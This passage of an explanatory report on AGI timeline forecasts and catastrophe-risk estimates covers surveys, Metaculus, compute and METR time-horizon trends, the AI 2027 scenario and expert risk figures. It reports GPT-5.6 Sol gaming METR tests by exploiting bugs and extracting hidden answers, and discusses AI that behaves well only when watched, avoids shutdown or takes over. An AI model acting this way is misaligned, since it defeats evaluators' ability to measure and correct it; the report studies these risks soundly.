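Metaculus awards points, not money, for accurate forecasts. Forecasters on its AGI questions spread their probability over possible dates, and the site combines their forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus sets out specific tests so that people can agree on whether AGI has arrived, and a single system has to pass all of them.

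| "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Passes a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges can use text, images and audio |
| Scores at least 90 percent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to | Scores at least 90 percent on average, and 75 percent in every subject, on a broad exam of academic knowledge |
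| Matches the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solves at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learns to explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weaker version (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the stronger one (about 1,900).

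Neither list describes AI that could do most people's jobs. A system might pass every test in the first list and still be unable to manage a project for a month. The second list is harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's standard in one respect, because it includes the model car and the Institute's standard leaves out physical work, but it is much easier in other respects. The Loebner competition no longer runs, so the date for weakly general AI depends partly on whether anyone organises a suitable substitute, and some of the remaining wait may be unrelated to AI's abilities.

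Forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasters once expected AGI to take 50 years, but by 2025 they expected it in about five, or around 2030, even for the stronger version that includes robotics. By July 2026, the date for that version had slipped to late 2032.

A slip of this size can happen without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. If a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already, her median is always the same number of years ahead. Her date therefore moves back by a year for every year that passes without AGI. Much of the slip on Metaculus could have happened this way. But the slip does suggest that the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 did not persuade forecasters to expect the robotics version at an earlier date.

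### Who answers, and who does not

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, down from 15 percent in 2023. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 replies. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic worried that those who replied might differ from those who did not, and estimated that the team had spent $138,000 on payments to respondents. The critic suggested inviting 4,000 researchers at random and paying each around $100. The survey would be smaller, but if most of those invited took part, its results would better represent researchers in general.

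Grace replies in the FAQ that a low response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that a similar study of AI researchers had a rate of only 4 percent. The vague invitation should stop people from choosing to take part because of their views on AI risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. This completion rate is good evidence that few people quit when they reached a question they disliked, but weaker evidence about the large majority who never replied.

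The known biases mostly suggest that the survey's dates are too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner than other respondents. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

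Including more AI company staff would probably make the forecast date earlier, but might not make it more accurate. These staff have the advantage of having seen unreleased systems. But their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI succeeding, and they work with colleagues who expect it to succeed.

A newer poll shows how much results can depend on the question and the sample. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22 percent said that AGI already exists, 24 percent expected it within two years, and another 19 percent expected it in three to five, so about two thirds thought AGI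 was here or would be within five years. Yet 52 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must have held both views. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think, but it does show that some of them now disagree about whether AGI already exists.

### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

A common objection to all of these dates is that experts have been predicting AGI in about two decades for as long as the field has existed. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. A twenty-year forecast makes the subject sound urgent, but the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone can check it. The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar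 complaint about the 2023 survey, saying that such polls "don't have a good track record", according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*.

The surveys only partly fit this pattern. Between 2016 and 2024, the date given by researchers in the AI Impacts surveys became 19 years earlier, and the wait fell from 45 years to 18. If they had always said twenty years, the date would have become a year later every year. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected HLMI, on an easier definition, between 2040 and 2050, then about three or four decades away. Metaculus forecasters expect to wait much less than 15 years. However, the waits of 24 and 18 years in the last two AI Impacts surveys fall within the suspicious range. If researchers still say 18 years in 2030, the objection will look much stronger.

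Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from the fact that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence if everyone is reacting to the same news. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters all saw ChatGPT, and many have read the same forecasts, so one surprising product can shift the results of several methods at once. The expert panel behind the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concluded in its latest report that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be today, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

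None of this shows that the people who now give the earliest dates are the best forecasters. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after a few fast years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the most promising way to tell skill from luck, because its members also answer questions whose answers will be known within a year or two. But skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predictions about 2050. Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

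## How dates are calculated from computing power and task length

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They choose a quantity that has grown steadily for years, decide what level would correspond to AGI or something close to it, and extend the trend to see when it will reach that level. The two best-known calculations use the computing power needed to train an AI system and the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

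### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report on when transformative AI would become affordable. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so she looked to biology for estimates. Her method has three steps:

1. Estimate the computation needed. Cotra's lowest estimate, or "anchor", starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs by adulthood. Her highest, about 10^41, is the computation of every nervous system over the whole of evolution. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which estimate what it would take to train a neural network of roughly the brain's power.
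2. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year, as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow.
3. Find the year with a 50 percent chance that developers can afford what they need. Cotra's answer was about 2050.

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. The lowest looks too low, because GPT-4 did not transform society even though Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 20 times as many operations.

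In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now required only AI that could automate AI research, because it could soon produce the remaining capabilities. She also thought it more likely than before that AI could learn what it needed from short tasks, which take much less computation to train on than long ones. Some systems had also improved faster than she expected.

Her assumption about algorithms now also looks too cautious. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, which would reduce it roughly 16-fold over a decade. The threefold annual gain that Cunningham and colleagues use would reduce it about 59,000-fold over the same period.

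### METR's time horizon

Nobody can check an estimate of how much computation AGI needs until AGI exists. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), avoids this problem by measuring what AI systems can already do. The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

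METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Every model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to each model's results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

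The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task would take a person, not how long a model can work alone. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. On an earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always passed around a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

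The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
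| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The margins of error are wide. For Opus 4.5, the 95 percent range runs from just under three hours to just over twelve.

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. The horizon has doubled every 196 days (about six and a half months) since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. METR calculated the 89-day figure before March 2026, when it fixed a modelling error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter, so the corrected doubling time is probably somewhat longer.

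Forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's new figures, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and cannot keep expanding it as quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

### Extending the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a target is:

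time needed = doubling time × log2(target / present horizon)

A work month is about 167 hours. To reach that from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, which takes 3.4 doublings. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours from the same starting point takes seven doublings.

| Target | At 89 days per doubling | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
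| Work year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |

If the projection starts from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI would reach tasks that are one work month long between early 2027 and early 2028, and tasks that are one work year long between the end of 2027 and spring 2030.

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview were eight hours, every date would be one doubling time later. But if the horizon doubles every seven months instead of every four, the wait is 75 percent longer. The starting point still has some effect. At the same seven-month pace, METR's original trend line did not reach a work month until 2030, while a projection from Mythos Preview reaches it in 2028 because recent models have been well above that line.

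### Where the calculation breaks down

None of METR's tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so a work month is over five times longer than any of them. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. The longest estimates are probably too long, and METR thinks correcting for such errors could cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent.

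There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fall in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics are public, so a developer could inflate its model's horizon without meaning to.

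The curve fitting can also give a model a shorter horizon for doing better on easy tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve fall more gently, which pushes its halfway point further out. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12.

Cheating caused more trouble when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

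- Counted as failures, they give 11.3 hours.
- Left out, they give 71 hours, with a 95 percent range of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counted as successes, they give more than 270 hours, which is already well over a work month.

METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The highest and lowest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

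A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most work. At 80 percent, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 70 minutes. That gap is 3.4 doublings, so the forecast date for month-long tasks is about 13 months later at 80 percent than at 50 percent if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly two years later if it doubles every seven. Some jobs need 98 percent or more, but METR says it can't measure a 99 percent horizon without far more tasks.

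Even a reliable horizon might be a poor guide to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none involves working with another person. The professionals it pays to do them are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new recruit could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on reading the screen. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers.

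Most of these faults affect the estimated length of the horizon more than its growth rate. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so large timing errors barely change the long-run doubling time. The acceleration since 2024 is less certain because it depends on long tasks, most of which METR did not time. Planners can therefore trust the steady exponential growth since 2019 more than the 89-day figure.

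### From task length to superintelligence

A forecaster still has to decide what horizon would be long enough. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built a model that starts with this decision and ends with superintelligence. The model first forecasts the automation of coding, then of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*).

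The model's first milestone is the automated coder. A leading AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster picks the time horizon an automated coder would need and converts it into "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with software efficiency. The model then projects when developers will have enough, allowing for the help AI already gives them. After that, AI gradually takes over research taste as well, and the feedback between better AI and faster research determines how soon superintelligence follows. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added to the model the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

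The required horizon is mostly a matter of judgement. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from three years of work to one, at 80 percent reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. There may be no right number, since people can keep a project going for as long as it takes, and AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon too. Doubling at a steady rate would never reach an infinite horizon, so each doubling would eventually have to take less time than the last.

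The date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Opus 4.6's horizon of 70 minutes is 10.7 doublings short of a work year, which would take 43 months at a constant four months each. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the wait is only 27 months. Acceleration also makes the starting point matter much less. A horizon ten times shorter would delay the date by 13 months under constant doubling, but by only about 4 months with acceleration. In 2025, the blogger titotal similarly objected that the accelerating curve in an earlier version of the model gave early dates almost regardless of what AI could do at the start. METR notes that in the newer model, the setting that controls the acceleration can by itself move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what its value should be.

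The AI Futures Project accepts this criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its August revision, added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The project gives most weight to the speed-up method. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

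The date again depends on the current speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study, is a factor of 1.04, and the same calculation then gives spring 2030. With the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, it gives autumn 2027.

One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raised a more basic objection: even a large speed-up for human programmers does not show that a company could do without them. A reply argued that AI will take over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair guide to how much of the work is left. Both could be right for a while, since the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Readers also doubted the revenue method, because a company can sell more AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers.

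All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo. But the forecasters chose the inputs for each method themselves, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without realising it. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had seen results from the simple version of the speed-up method before choosing his inputs. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential models like this one as critically as they would a climate model.

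### AI 2027 and how it has fared

In April 2025, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, turned an earlier set of these forecasts into a detailed story. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models early in 2027. OpenBrain soon has 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder running at 30 times human speed. The copies make algorithms improve four times as fast, but overall progress is only twice as fast, because about half of past progress came from more computing power.

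In the story, AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. OpenBrain discovers that its best system is misaligned, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both outcomes.

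The AI 2027 scenario follows what its authors described as roughly their mode, meaning the single most likely timing, and their medians were later than the title suggests. A median comes after the mode when a forecaster sees some chance of very long delays. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole.

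The scenario's writers have been checking it by comparing its pace with that of real events. If something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 in reality, progress is running at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. They put progress at about 65 percent in April 2026 and 70 to 90 percent in August. Some of this increase may come from a change in method, because for the August figure they dropped several older predictions and separated AI's effect on research inside companies from its effect outside them. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

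The authors judged the early-2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, "very on-point". The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. It described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which does not appear to have happened, and gave OpenBrain better security than real companies have achieved. The authors' largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown, according to a survey they were tracking. So the scenario has been more accurate about technology than about how governments and the public respond. Planners should be careful with its later chapters, where those responses decide the outcome.

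The forecasters' own median dates got later during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both cited METR's faster trend and rapid progress in coding. The August revision made the dates slightly earlier again. According to a reader who quoted figures from the model's website, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then November 2028.

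The two have worked on the same model with the same data for more than a year, but their forecasts have not converged, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning". He expects later dates partly because he allows more for mistakes in the model. The previous model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger kind of automated coder. Lifland chose 2030, and he now thinks his date was closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also thinks the model's forecasts are too confident. He puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 percent, compared with the model's 70 percent.

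Since August, all three have forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. Their dates therefore leave out any delay from new laws, treaties or voluntary pauses. A government considering such measures would have to estimate that delay separately.

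## How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon does not necessarily expect a catastrophe. *AI 2027* has two endings, which start from the same technology in the same year but differ in whether people regain control. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a forecaster has to say what would go wrong after the technology arrives.

### The argument in four steps

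Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument for danger as six premises, so that readers could dispute them one at a time. They reduce to four claims:

1. Developers build AI that makes plans and outperforms the best people at work that brings power, such as research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems have goals their developers did not intend. Such systems may be much easier to build than safe ones, and may still look good enough to release.
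3. Those systems gain the means to act on their goals. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire them whatever it ultimately wants.
4. People fail to correct the systems and permanently lose control of their future.

A reader can doubt any step in the argument that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. Today's methods might never produce such a system, or training might give it roughly the right goals. A clever system might lack the machinery and allies it needs to do serious harm. People might also learn from early failures and fix the problem before anything irreversible happens.

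The overall probability is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. The table shows three invented forecasters.

| Step | Anna | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build superintelligence this century | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Its goals are misaligned | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It gains the means to act on them | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| People fail to correct it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
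| **Catastrophe** | **2.5%** | **12%** | **35%** |

Ben never differs from either of the others by more than 20 points, yet Chloe's total is 14 times Anna's.

Multiplying a long chain of moderate probabilities will also give too low a total if the forecaster forgets that early steps happening would make the later ones more likely. Someone who thinks Anna and Chloe are equally likely to be right should average their totals, which gives 19 percent. Ben's figure for each step is the exact average of theirs, but multiplying his figures gives only 12 percent. That is too low because if the early steps happen, Chloe is more likely to be right, and the later steps then deserve higher figures than Ben gave them.

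Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 percent by 2070, which he called "highly-unstable" and raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Multiplying six premises at 61 percent each gives about 5 percent, and at 68 percent each about 10 percent, so he could have doubled his estimate by raising the probability of each premise only slightly.

Carlsmith counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if people survive. Extinction would be harder to cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and that some depend little on modern infrastructure. An AI system that destroyed every major institution would still need another way to kill the survivors. Estimates for extinction alone should therefore be lower than estimates that include loss of control, but many surveys combine the two outcomes.

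Researchers can test parts of the argument now. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks it into narrower claims, including claims about whether a system knows it is an AI and can tell training from real use. A system that could tell the difference might behave well only while its developers were watching.

### Misuse and concentrated power

An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could also cause a catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 officials and specialists in Washington, where several speakers warned that better AI reasoning could let people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a catastrophe would require a capable system, someone who wants to do harm and a failure of the defences.

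Power could also become concentrated among a few people. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A small group with obedient AI might not need them. Better alignment would reduce the danger of AI escaping human control but could make this one worse, because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys.

Each of these routes adds to the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 percent from misaligned AI and, independently, 5 percent from misuse, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.75 percent.

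For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if policy did not change. When they named their top three concerns, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 percent included the centralisation of power, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts still put the chance of catastrophe from each of these two risks above 10 percent when they assumed cost-effective countermeasures.

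However, the study used a low threshold for catastrophe. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy would each qualify. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. These results are therefore very weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question doesn't specify a time frame. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures, with about a quarter of respondents putting the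 chance at 25 percent or more.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about the same outcome, but only if it came from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, double the figure for the general question. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have got the lower answer. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues found that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

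A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else. Portfolio cites another study, in which only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

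Some AI company staff have given much higher probabilities of catastrophe, and by earlier dates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

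*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two even higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging figures like these makes no sense, because they refer to different periods or conditions.

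These estimates also come from people who chose to speak. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving gave his in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which says it found participants through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Choosing respondents this way can greatly change the result. When organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question as AI Impacts, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

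### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether debate could narrow such gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on the dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning.

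By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Neither group's forecasts had moved much towards the other's.

The prizes could do little to improve forecasts for 2100, because nobody can check those for decades. Superforecasters usually start with how often something has happened before, and many past predictions that the world would end have been wrong. The experts thought a machine more capable than people was so new that the historical record offered little reassurance. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

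By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table's figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group had given to what AI actually achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
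| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. But the experts were too optimistic about green technology, and the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most accurate forecasters did not share a particular view on long-term risk. Only a few questions were about AI, so these results are weak evidence about who is right on AI.

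The superforecasters' forecasting errors mainly affect the first step of the argument, whether superintelligence is coming, and correcting them would not close the gap. If a superforecaster who had given superintelligence a 50 percent chance this century became certain of it, her 0.38 percent estimate would rise only to 0.76 percent, unless she also changed her mind about a later step. She might, because faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes.

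The institute returned to the subject with its standing panel in late spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that killed more than a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives these medians:

| By | Experts | Superforecasters |
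|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for a similar event by 2100 were 12 percent for AI experts and about 2 percent for superforecasters. The gap between experts and superforecasters looks much smaller in the newer panel, but the participants are different, and the experts now include economists and policy specialists. When the institute told panellists to assume rapid AI progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled. Forecasters at both ends of the range agreed that slower progress would make a catastrophe much less likely. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is far above the panel's 2 percent for a smaller catastrophe by 2050.

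### Looking for events that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also held a smaller, more intensive debate between 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. If each group gave the four steps above equal probabilities, the concerned group would have to give each step 67 percent and the sceptics 19 percent to reach these totals.

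The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that answering a question like this would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

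The groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do severe harm and what form it would take. The experts will probably still disagree in 2030, so governments are unlikely to have a consensus to guide their planning before then.

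### The case for expecting catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks the last three steps are close to certain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) holds that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. MIRI argues that nothing limits AI to human-level ability and that a superintelligent system would pursue goals. Those goals would very likely be wrong, it argues, because developers can't choose or inspect the goals that training produces. MIRI expects that such a system would out-plan anyone who tried to stop it. To show how quickly AI can improve, MIRI cites the board game Go, in which AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year.

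A sceptic can answer that a program can play millions of games of Go against itself because Go has fixed rules and an immediate score. An AI system couldn't practise taking over a country this way, and it would need people, factories and experiments that it cannot speed up by thinking. MIRI's forecast also assumes that the field keeps using its present methods. Someone who fully accepts the forecast could still give a low overall estimate of catastrophe if she expects researchers to learn how to control AI before they build superintelligence.

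Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, base their arguments on how uncertain the risk is. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio worries most about systems that act on their own instead of only answering questions. Both signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), alongside researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

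Hinton's figure is best read as a warning against complacency. MIRI quotes him giving 10 percent over 20 years on one occasion and, in April 2024, more than 50 percent for "the existential threat". Knowing how to build neural networks also does not make someone an expert on how armies, companies and governments would respond to them. But the sceptics have no better record to calculate from, and they cannot show that the risk is close to zero if it cannot be estimated.

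### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

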